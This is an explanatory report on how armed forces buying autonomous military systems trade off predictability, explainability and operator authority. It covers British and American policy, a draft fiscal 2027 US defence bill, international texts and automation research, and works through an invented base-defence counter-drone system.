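# Explainability, predictability and operator authority in buying autonomous military systems

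## The three requirements and why they conflict

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects some of its own actions without a person commanding each one. Armed forces have owned such machines for decades. The close-in weapon system, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against missiles, identifies threats mainly by speed and heading, and an anti-radiation missile homes in on signals that resemble an enemy radar's. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These systems can do more, but users find it harder to predict what they will do.

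A force that buys an autonomous system has to decide how much predictability, explainability and operator authority it wants. The operator is the person who sets the system's task, watches it and can intervene. Predictability lets the operator foresee what the system will do, explainability lets the operator learn why it acted, and operator authority is the power to direct or stop it. Increasing one of these often reduces another or makes the system worse at its military job.

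People still disagree about what counts as autonomous. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, uses a definition shared by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense: an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. The ship's gun and the anti-radiation missile both qualify, though they contain little or no artificial intelligence. A stricter 2017 definition from the British Ministry of Defence, quoted by Krause (2021) in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, requires the system to understand "high-level intent and direction" and choose among courses of action. The missile arguably does not meet that definition. In July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complained that no one could agree on the term.

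A buyer can manage without a settled definition of autonomy. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats autonomy as a matter of degree. One approach it describes is to identify, for each task, which actions the system can carry out by itself. For example, a machine may search and classify on its own but have to wait for a person's approval before it fires.

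### Each property without the others

Predictability is how well a trained operator can anticipate what the system will do in a given situation. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, distinguish it from reliability because failure can be predictable. A camera that always loses its target in fog is unreliable in fog, but its operator knows what to expect. Predictability also differs from accuracy. Richard (2026), in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*, a readout of a United Nations webinar, reports a panellist's definition of accuracy as the percentage of correct answers on a test set. That percentage covers only the scenarios in the test, whereas predictability has to hold across all the circumstances in which a force expects to use the weapon.

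Explainability is how well the system can give an operator true and usable reasons for what it did or proposes. A neural network, the usual tool for image recognition, does not explain its own workings, so engineers sometimes fit a second, simpler model to its outputs and take the reasons from that. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that these simpler models are approximations, so an operator may get a clear, usable reason that is not the true one. Transparency is a related idea, meaning what the display shows of the system's state, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Marijan, following the US National Academies, distinguishes the two by time. The display helps the operator while the system is acting, and explanation concerns what it has already done.

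Operator authority is the power to set limits on an autonomous system and to approve, refuse, redirect or stop its actions, with the time and information needed to use that power.

A pressure mine is predictable and explainable, since any engineer can say what it will do under a given weight and how it works, but nobody can redirect it once it is in the ground. The operator of an opaque image recogniser with a stop button can halt it but cannot predict its next answer or learn the reason for its last one. A system can also be explainable without being predictable or under an operator's control. If each drone in a swarm logged the rule and sensor reading behind every turn, investigators could reconstruct the whole flight afterwards, but no operator could have predicted it, because the drones react to one another. Spazian and colleagues list swarms among the settings where such hidden interactions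 produce unintended effects.

### UNIDIR's distinction

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study that much of the later literature builds on, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. As Marijan summarises it, a system is technically predictable if it behaves as its testing and training data would lead one to expect, and operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate its actions and their effects in the field. A mine is predictable in the technical sense because its mechanism works as expected, but it is less predictable in the operational sense because the person who laid it cannot know who will step on it, or when.

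Holland Michel discusses predictability alongside understandability, a term he prefers to explainability. Understandability depends on both the technical question of whether anyone can trace how the system reached an output and a person's ability to follow the explanation. If the designer can follow an explanation but a corporal on a night shift can't, the system is understandable only to the designer.

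A buyer therefore cannot specify either property the way it would specify weight or range. Spazian and colleagues say that neither is static or universally measurable, because both depend on who is using the system and where. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that has done well in Ukraine and is then moved to a desert. Although the software is the same, its users can no longer be sure what it will do. A requirement for predictability therefore has to name the users and conditions it applies to.

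Wood argues that a soldier who knows when a weapon will work and when it will not, and acts on that knowledge, does not need to know how it works internally. In Wood's view, explanations mostly help designers and troubleshooters. The argument is convincing for the ship's gun, which responds to a few measurable quantities that training can cover. It is weaker for a neural network monitoring open sky, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions that could affect it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in such a model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that testers cannot try every case. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further, arguing that an opaque system is always somewhat unpredictable, which narrows the permissible uses of a weapon. Wood's argument concerns soldiers in the field, but Marijan objects that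 investigators also need some explanation after an accident to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person chose badly.

### An invented example

To illustrate the conflicts, this section uses an invented system that defends an air base against small drones. Radar and cameras detect anything that flies nearby. A recogniser, a neural network trained on images and radar tracks, sorts the objects into drones, birds and friendly aircraft. Interceptor drones are stored in launch boxes and launched to ram or net an intruder. One operator sits at a console, and the base commander is accountable for how the operator uses the system.

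There is a real need for such a system, though this one is invented. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) describes a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. She also reports that, in a November 2026 memorandum, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction".

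In a hypothetical case, an intruder appears two kilometres from the fence and flies towards it at 20 metres a second, reaching it in 100 seconds. If the recogniser needs 10 seconds to classify the intruder and an interceptor needs 40 to reach it, 50 seconds remain for everything the operator has to do.

### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe control over an autonomous military system by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the hypothetical system proposes an interception and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it launches by itself while the operator watches and can call the interceptor back. With a human out of the loop, it launches and nobody supervises the individual engagement. Finer scales, known as levels of automation, divide the same range into more steps.

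The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to how much control an operator has. If five drones arrive together, an operator in the loop with 50 seconds for five approvals has ten seconds for each and may do little more than press the button. An operator on the loop approves nothing, but may well have shaped the outcome more if, that morning, they barred all launches over the neighbouring village and set the system to ignore anything on the airfield's flight schedule.

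The labels also focus on one person at one moment. Spazian and colleagues call the human element in the use of force "distributed and context dependent", with political leaders, developers, commanders and operators all contributing, often long before an attack. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) likewise describes a spectrum in how people and machines share choices. The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment and does not prescribe a place in the loop. To learn whether an operator has authority, a buyer has to ask what the operator can see, how long they have, which alternatives they can choose and what happens if they do nothing.

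### Where the buyer settles these questions

Defence acquisition is the process by which a force obtains equipment. It starts with a need, such as stopping drones from getting onto a base. Officials turn the need into requirements, which state what a solution must do and how well. Companies offer competing designs, and the buyer compares them and signs a contract with the winner, which builds the system. Trials then show whether the system meets the requirements. If it does, the buyer formally accepts it and it enters service, where it stays for years and receives updates. This last stage matters more than usual with machine learning, because a retrained recogniser may behave differently from the one that passed the trials. Real programmes overlap or repeat these stages.

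Human factors integration, which Americans call human systems integration, means fitting equipment to people throughout this process. Specialists work out how many people the system needs, what skills and training they must have, how the displays and controls should work and what could hurt someone. For the invented system, they would ask early on whether one operator can handle five intruders. If the buyer learns only after signing the contract that one operator can't, the remaining choices are a costly redesign, an unbudgeted second operator, or a console that fails when there are many intruders.

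Rules such as JSP 936, the British policy on dependable AI in defence, reach the programme by the same route. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) argue for building governance into every stage of a military AI system's life through tools such as procurement, doctrine and training. Buyer and seller can still each leave responsibility to the other. Richard reports a panellist as saying that vendors attach caveats to their evaluations and leave responsibility for use with the armed forces, while policymakers may assume that the engineers have already dealt with law and ethics.

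Haste makes that gap harder to close. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The November memorandum was meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Some of Richard's panellists, by contrast, blamed a "fabricated urgency" for shortcuts in testing and asked states to slow procurement down. Troops at a base with drones overhead could fairly object that the urgency is real, but a hurried purchase may leave the operator with a system that they cannot stop in time.

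### The conflicts

The price of all three properties shows up in performance, meaning how well the people and the machine together do the military task.

Requiring approval slows the response. If the invented system's operator takes 15 seconds over each of the five intruders, only three approvals fit into the 50 seconds available, and two drones reach the fence. Automatic launch would have engaged all five, but it would also have engaged a visiting helicopter that the recogniser mistook for a drone. The time spent on approval gives the operator a chance to catch that mistake.

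Reading an explanation takes up the same seconds. A display that gives the recogniser's reasons, such as rotor sound, flight path and resemblance to a known model, takes perhaps five seconds to read, half the time the operator has for each drone. Marijan notes that the National Academies consider display transparency most relevant when time is short and explanation most useful when people have time to examine it. The console could therefore show a class and a level of uncertainty during the attack, and save the reasons for review the next morning.

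Requiring explainability may also limit the choice of software, because the models that are easiest to follow, such as short decision trees, may not be the best at recognising drones. This conflict is less certain than buyers often assume. One speaker in Richard's readout said that making a model more capable tends to make it less explainable without necessarily making it more accurate, and cited research in which small purpose-built models beat large general ones on specialist tasks. A supplier who claims that a model must be opaque to be accurate should have to show this for the buyer's particular task.

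Limits on a system's behaviour make it easier to predict but reduce its options. If the hypothetical interceptors may never cross the village, the operator knows where they will not go, but an intruder that flies over it gets through. Krause describes errors in both directions. Giving a system more freedom than its abilities justify can encourage too much trust, while restricting a capable system too tightly leads people to rely on it too little and miss out on what it could have done.

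An enemy can exploit behaviour that an operator can foresee. Suppose the recogniser treats everything slow and erratic as a bird. The operator can learn that rule in training. Even if the rule is kept secret, an attacker can learn it by sending cheap drones at the fence on several nights and noting which ones draw a response. Marijan warns that openness about how a system works can also show an attacker where to interfere with it. Making the system unpredictable is a doubtful remedy, because behaviour that surprises the attacker may surprise the operator too. Varying things the operator does not need to foresee, such as which launch box fires first, causes the operator much less difficulty.

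Operator authority over a distant machine also depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) notes that a more capable automated platform needs less remote control, so it uses less bandwidth and holds up better in contested radio conditions. An interceptor that finishes its attack after losing the link is harder to defeat, but nobody can call it off during those seconds. If it is designed to turn back when the link drops, the operator keeps authority, but the attacker can make it turn back by jamming the link.

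Every buyer wants reliability, but the better the automation works, the less ready people are to step in when it fails. Human factors specialists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output without enough checking. They contrast it with calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Operators need to see some errors to calibrate their trust, and a good system makes few. Suppose the invented recogniser mislabels one object in a thousand and the operator checks fifty a day. A mistake then turns up about once in twenty working days. If the supplier cuts the error rate to one in ten thousand, the base is safer on almost every day of the year, but a mistake turns up only about once in two hundred working days, and the operator has less and less reason to keep looking for one.

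## Finding out which rules bind the programme

A programme can trade explanation against speed only where the rules allow it. The team buying the invented base-defence system needs to know which texts apply and how binding each one is before it writes its requirements.

Law, meaning statutes and treaties, binds the whole government, and a defence ministry cannot change it alone. Mandatory policy is a ministry's instruction to its own staff. The ministry can rewrite it at will and usually names an official who can grant exceptions. A supplier has to follow it only if the contract repeats it. Advice covers the standards, principles and guidance that a team may depart from for a good reason. A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding on the supplier by writing it into the contract, and a legislature can turn a ministry's policy into law.

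For each text, the team should record the version and date, the exact wording on predictability, explanation and operator authority, who checks compliance and at which stage, and who can waive the requirements. The exact wording matters because in British policy "must" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, and a single paragraph often contains both.

Law covers the three properties in the least detail. The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, which a commander can hardly do without being able to foresee what a weapon will strike. But no treaty in force sets a level of predictability or explanation for autonomous weapons, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Most of the detailed rules are therefore in policy.

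### British policy

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication, or JSP, is an instruction to the whole ministry, and this one applies to all staff from first concept to disposal. It covers object recognition software, so it would apply to the invented recogniser. A team that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it, but must assess and manage the added risk.

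JSP 936 has five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity means assessing the system's effects on everyone, including the people it targets. Reliability corresponds roughly to predictability, understanding to explainability, and responsibility to operator authority.

Under the policy, a reliable system's outputs need not be entirely predictable, as long as its behaviour stays within acceptable performance criteria. The team must define the operating context, communicate it to operators and risk owners, and bound the system's behaviour in space, time or function. The invented system's ban on crossing the village is a limit in space, and a ban on launches during scheduled flights would be a limit in time. The team must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to inputs that it was not designed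 for but could reasonably be expected to encounter, such as a weather balloon.

The requirement for "understanding" is less demanding than it sounds. The team must identify each group that deals with the system and how much that group needs to understand, and it should build in the means to provide that understanding. The ministry concedes that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in human terms. In those cases it relies on testing, which can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain a particular output. A British programme could therefore comply without giving the operator a reason for each classification. That fits Wood's view that soldiers can do without explanations, but it is open to Marijan's objection about accident investigations, since an average error rate cannot show why an interceptor flew at a particular helicopter.

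For operator authority, the programme must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable in each agreed context of use. It must re-examine both if the context changes, for example if the invented system moves from an isolated airfield to one beside a town, even if the software stays the same.

The team assesses ethical risk at the outset and repeats the assessment whenever a material change alters the risk. Who has to approve the project depends on the resulting rating, and the most serious cases go up to ministers. AI that contributes to "kinetic effects" (physical force) gets special attention. Each major defence organisation appoints a responsible AI senior officer, and its executive board must send the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its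 users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

The rating has a weakness when operator authority is counted as a safeguard, because it uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the team lists the operator's power to recall an interceptor as a safeguard against hitting a helicopter. The rating falls, and a more junior official may be able to approve the project. If the operator in fact has too little time to use the recall, the project has avoided senior scrutiny because of the assumption that most needed checking. An approver should ask what evidence supports each safeguard before accepting the rating.

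The 2024 directive is only Part 1. It leaves the framework for ethical risk assessment, and much of the detail on senior officers' duties, to a Part 2. It refers teams to interim tools from the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's policy office for the subject. A team should ask that unit which version is current before relying on Part 1 alone.

JSP 912 makes human factors integration mandatory in all British defence acquisition projects, whether or not they contain AI. It sets no test for explainability or autonomy, but it complements JSP 936, which requires the project team to decide what the operator needs to understand. The team then uses the human factors work to find out whether the operator can understand it.

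### The American directive

The American counterpart is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is mandatory policy and covers only weapons, so a surveillance drone with the same recogniser would fall outside it. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

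The directive also requires the weapon to function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. It must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not require the system to explain its choice of target, so an operator with a compliant console might still not know why the recogniser classified something as a drone.

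Two senior reviews enforce these demands, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since taken an interest in such waivers. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

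The invented system would probably be exempt from both reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. If the operator approves each launch, the system is exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous. The design requirements apply in either case, but no senior official checks in advance that the system meets them. The base-defence exemption also assumes that the system hits only its intended targets. A recogniser that can mistake a helicopter for a drone puts people at risk even if the system is meant to target only objects.

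The department's AI strategy of January 2026 directs officials to field AI faster and remove internal obstacles. It also concerns the limits suppliers may place on use. A presidential order in June 2026 also aimed to speed up adoption. A programme manager may give these documents more weight because they come with political attention, but pressure to hurry does not cancel a design requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July/August 2026) still treats the 2023 directive as the existing policy. A manager who thinks a requirement takes too much time should seek a waiver from the official who can grant one, and keep the record.

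### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Each year Congress passes a defence authorization act, which sets policy for the armed forces and approves programmes. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a long section on autonomous weapons in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. That section, Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write much of the directive into statute, so a defense secretary could no longer revise it by memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association, the section largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its supporters did not see the rules as an obstacle to adoption.

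The draft is more specific than the directive about the operator's powers. As far as practicable, a covered system would have to:

- let operators supervise it during a mission and intervene in or end its use of force
- include fail-safes for manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it
- give operators enough information on its status and "decision logic" to understand and control it
- keep records of target selection, decision logic and operator actions for review after an engagement.

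The last two items would require explanation, which the directive does not. A log of sensor readings and confidence scores might satisfy the requirement for records, but operators would need something they could follow during the mission. The draft does not define decision logic, and it is unclear what would count as decision logic in a neural network.

Training gets unusual attention. Operators would have to pass regular assessments in identifying and engaging targets manually, so that they could continue without the automation. They would also be able to report concerns about the interface without fear of reprisal. This reporting would matter to the invented programme because an operator may notice long before an accident that the job is too much for one person.

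The two reviews would remain, but the Pentagon's research chief, or another official whom the secretary picks, would now conduct both in consultation with the vice chairman. Before development, the reviewer would have to verify that the design could accommodate different levels of human oversight "without requiring redesign". This is sensible, since a console built only for supervision may have no good way to add approvals later. Before fielding, the reviewer would need a demonstration that interfaces, training and tactics let people exercise judgment, and a plan to monitor changes in data and surroundings.

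Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A supplier might argue that a retrained recogniser is such a variant, although the draft separately requires testing of later changes to the system. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget request the department had cut by two-thirds, would oversee that testing.

The draft would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would collect malfunctions, failures in the interaction between operator and machine, and cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the system never fired. That last category is valuable because near misses are far more common than accidents. MeriTalk reports that the House version proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

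Despite this detail, the Senate draft would do little to regulate the invented system. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by objects. The comparable exemption in the directive removes only the senior reviews, while the draft's also removes the requirements for supervision, intervention, fail-safes and records. The section also applies only to "lethal" autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. It never defines "lethal", so a buyer could argue that it doesn't cover a drone that nets other drones. A further clause states that nothing in the section prevents rapid development and deployment in a crisis or war, and describes the whole section as temporary until the technology matures.

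Others wanted Congress to go further. Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argued that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong limits in the final act.

The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators drew from both bills. The committee's announcement does not list which provisions the text kept, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers released versions that still differed. A programme team should therefore treat every part of section 1647, including the incident repository, as a June proposal until it finds that part in an enacted statute.

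Section 113 of the December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), concerns standards for networked, autonomous, kinetic defences against small drones. No section of the Senate's June draft has that heading. Section 226 covers the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels. Headings show only the subject, but the invented programme's team is buying base defences, so it would need to read section 113 before almost anything else in the bill.

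The Senate draft is still useful as a design checklist, because adding a recording function during design costs much less than adding it after delivery. The team can choose to adopt such features, as long as nobody tells the supplier that the law already requires them.

### NATO, Europe, ISO and the United Nations

Outside national policy, most texts are political commitments or advice. NATO allies adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest of these to operator authority, calls for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. The UK Ministry of Defence considers its own principles closely aligned with NATO's and reports that a NATO review board is developing a certification standard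 for responsible AI. A certificate that several allies accept would be more useful to a buyer than the principles, because it would give suppliers a definite standard to meet.

In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps EU members cooperate on defence equipment, published guidance on trustworthy military AI. The guidance gives developers and buyers a common reference on matters such as verification and human factors, but it is not binding. Technical report 9241-810 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, catalogues human problems that such systems can cause, from effects on a single operator to effects on a whole organisation. ISO technical reports contain no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply" with this one gives the buyer nothing to test. The buyer has to pick out the relevant problems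 and turn them into its own requirements.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for over a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which keeps people responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. They later asked government experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The experts work by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. Any treaty would bind only the states that join it, so a programme should record it as law only once its own government has joined.

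### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

The Arms Control Association notes that the central phrase of the American directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. Critics object that without one, a reviewer cannot fail a design for not meeting the standard. A supplier can describe any arrangement as appropriate, from a person approving every launch to someone switching the system on in the morning.

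Defenders reply that no single level of human involvement could suit every weapon. The United States took this position in the UN talks in 2018. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) similarly requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That may mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. In that case, requiring a person to approve each shot would leave the crew undefended.

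The invented system supports the defenders on this point. Approving every launch is suitable when there is a single intruder on a day when helicopters are visiting, but not when there are five intruders at once. Both situations can arise at the same base, so any fixed level that the Pentagon wrote into a directive would be wrong for one of them.

A programme still needs to define the phrase. Context can settle what is appropriate only if someone describes it before the design is final. Otherwise the level of judgment will be whatever the finished machine permits. The U.S. Senate draft comes close to allowing this. It requires supervision and the power to intervene "when appropriate given system design", so a supplier who left out a recall link could argue that recall was inappropriate because the link was missing.

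The draft's two "levels of human judgment" do not supply a definition either. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those with moderate to high risk. The levels rank weapons by danger to determine how much of the testing regime applies, but do not specify what an operator must see, decide or be able to stop. JSP 936 is better because it requires the programme to describe human control for each context of use and revisit the description when the context changes, but it sets no minimum either.

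A programme can fill the gap itself. For each situation it expects, the invented programme would write down how much time and information the operator has, and what the system does by default. In the single-intruder case, the system might launch only if the operator approves. In the massed attack, it might be allowed to launch automatically inside a zone that the commander has closed to friendly aircraft. A reviewer could then dispute the numbers, and a tester could check them. The critics are right that the directive does not require a record in this form, but the remedy is to require one rather than to write a universal definition, which would fail for the reasons the defenders give.

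The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Text | Force | Predictability | Explanation | Operator authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 (UK Ministry of Defence) | Mandatory for ministry staff; teams may tailor it after assessing the risk | Define the operating context and bound behaviour | Give each group the understanding it needs; no reason required for each output | State where people exercise control in each context of use |
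| JSP 912 | Mandatory in all British defence acquisition projects | No separate test; human factors work covers users and training | No separate test; human factors work covers displays | No separate test; human factors work covers tasks and workload |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mandatory for American weapons; the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews | Function as anticipated; finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | Understandable interface that shows system status | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; clear procedures to switch functions on and off |
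| January 2026 AI strategy and June 2026 order | Instructions to American officials to speed up adoption | See Directive 3000.09 | See Directive 3000.09 | See Directive 3000.09 |
| Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate draft | Proposal of June 2026, not law | As in the directive, with monitoring after fielding | Information on decision logic; records for later review | Supervision, intervention and manual fail-safes, where the design makes them appropriate |
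| NATO principles | Political commitment | Reliability in defined uses | Understandable, transparent and traceable applications | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| European Defence Agency guidance | Advice | Recommended practice on verification | Part of the wider guidance on trustworthiness | Recommended practice on human factors |
| ISO technical report 9241-810 | Information only | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
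| UN guiding principles of 2019 | Political commitment | No specific level | No specific level | People keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons |

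## Deciding which decisions the machine takes

British and American policy both leave each programme to divide decisions between people and machine. The team has to do this before it fixes the design, because the division determines the number of operators, the displays and the radio links. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes design and development as the stage with potentially the greatest effect on human involvement. The paper comes from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, but does not represent ministry policy.

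A team can work in this order:

1. List the situations the system will meet and the tasks in each.
2. Decide how much of each task the machine does.
3. Work out who can help with the task, and what people and machine need from each other.
4. Look for ways in which each exchange between them could fail.
5. Choose, for each situation, between live supervision and authority delegated in advance.

The steps draw on separate lines of research, and the evidence behind some of them is thin.

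### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation at each stage is how much of the work the machine does. In choosing an action, a machine at a low level lists options for a person. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest it decides alone.

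A presentation hosted by NASA illustrates this with a collision-warning aid for pilots. The aid can help a pilot assess the traffic by displaying every nearby aircraft or only the one that poses the greatest threat. It can help the pilot decide what to do by offering a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or by giving a single instruction to climb.

A machine's levels of autonomy at different stages are largely independent, so one that classifies objects on its own may still need human approval for every launch. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that a product is "highly autonomous" unless the supplier specifies the stage.

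Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation by first considering how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is, how easily it fits with other systems and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. In the invented system, a wrong label on a screen does no harm if nobody acts on it, whereas a wrong launch could kill a helicopter crew. That is a reason to automate classification more fully than launching.

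### Routine gains and recovery from failure

Automation tends to help until it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted either a later stage or a higher level as more automation. For each outcome they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome rises consistently with automation, −1 if it falls consistently and 0 if it shows no consistent trend.

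| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the automation fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result is the least dependable. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four, so a buyer should not count on automation to relieve a busy operator.

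The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a failure, so the −0.90 is weakly supported. The correlations also show how consistently performance fell but not how far, because few of the original studies reported effect sizes.

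In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four offer little support for the trade-off, and in one of them routine performance got worse as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

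Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant had failed while the automated procedures still worked, and working automation may well help operators deal with a fault elsewhere. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect holds in complex real work is still an open question.

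The objection about the valve is sound, but it leaves the laboratory finding with little support from experienced crews. A programme should treat the trade-off as a risk to check with its own operators. The invented programme could run a simulated raid in which one group of operators approves launches and another only watches them. The team would then switch off the recogniser without warning and compare how many intruders each group stops by eye. If neither group can take over in time, keeping operators practised will not solve the problem, and the base needs another fallback, such as a second, independent sensor.

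### Working out who depends on whom

Several airlines that had ranked their cockpit automation in strict levels gave this up, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. They did so because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that fit no single ranking. Designers also cannot work out from a level of automation what to put on the console.

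Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson developed, starts from what team members need from one another. Its main tool is the interdependence analysis table. Analysts break a mission into tasks and subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each requires. They then name a performer, which may be a person or a machine, and colour-code whether it can do the job reliably, unreliably, only with help or not at all. A second set of colours shows whether each other team member can help, and whether that help is essential or merely improves reliability or efficiency. For example, a robot that searches a room may miss an object on a tall table, but the search becomes reliable if a person checks the table. If the performer is unreliable and nobody can help, the analysts have found a single point of failure.

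The analysts repeat the exercise with the roles changed. For each relationship, they ask who needs to observe what, who needs to predict what, and how the members can direct each other. The operator's needs correspond closely to transparency, predictability and operator authority. The designers then choose mechanisms to meet these needs, such as an alert or a recall button, and check that each new mechanism does not harm another relationship. For example, an extra alert may help the operator observe one interceptor but distract them from four others.

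*USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022), from the Naval Postgraduate School, applied the method to a mission that the US Marine Corps was considering. In this mission, a crewed aircraft launches a drone to search for enemy forces so that the aircraft can attack them. A ground station oversees the drone and takes control of it when the aircraft has to leave. The analysis covered 17 tasks, 33 subtasks and 85 required capacities, and compared a version with the drone as the main performer to one with the crewed aircraft in that role.

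The resulting requirements are more specific than a level of automation. The drone can aim its own sensors, but the crew must be able to see what they are aimed at and redirect them. The drone needs information about how busy the crew is, so that it can report a danger to the aircraft immediately and hold back less urgent sightings. During planning it can make recommendations, but only people can approve or adjust the control measures on the map. Because nobody can count on a link that carries continuous video, Drake and colleagues want the drone to process images on board and send only small files.

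None of this has been tested. Drake and colleagues assumed that no hardware or software would fail, and they did not evaluate the crew's mental workload, although overload is one of their main worries. They designed a simulator experiment but left it for later research. Other programmes cannot simply copy their solutions either. Their communications plan has the drone try four radio links for 20 seconds each and return to base after 80 seconds without a connection. An interceptor in the invented system reaches its target in 40 seconds, so one that lost contact at launch would strike before trying the third link.

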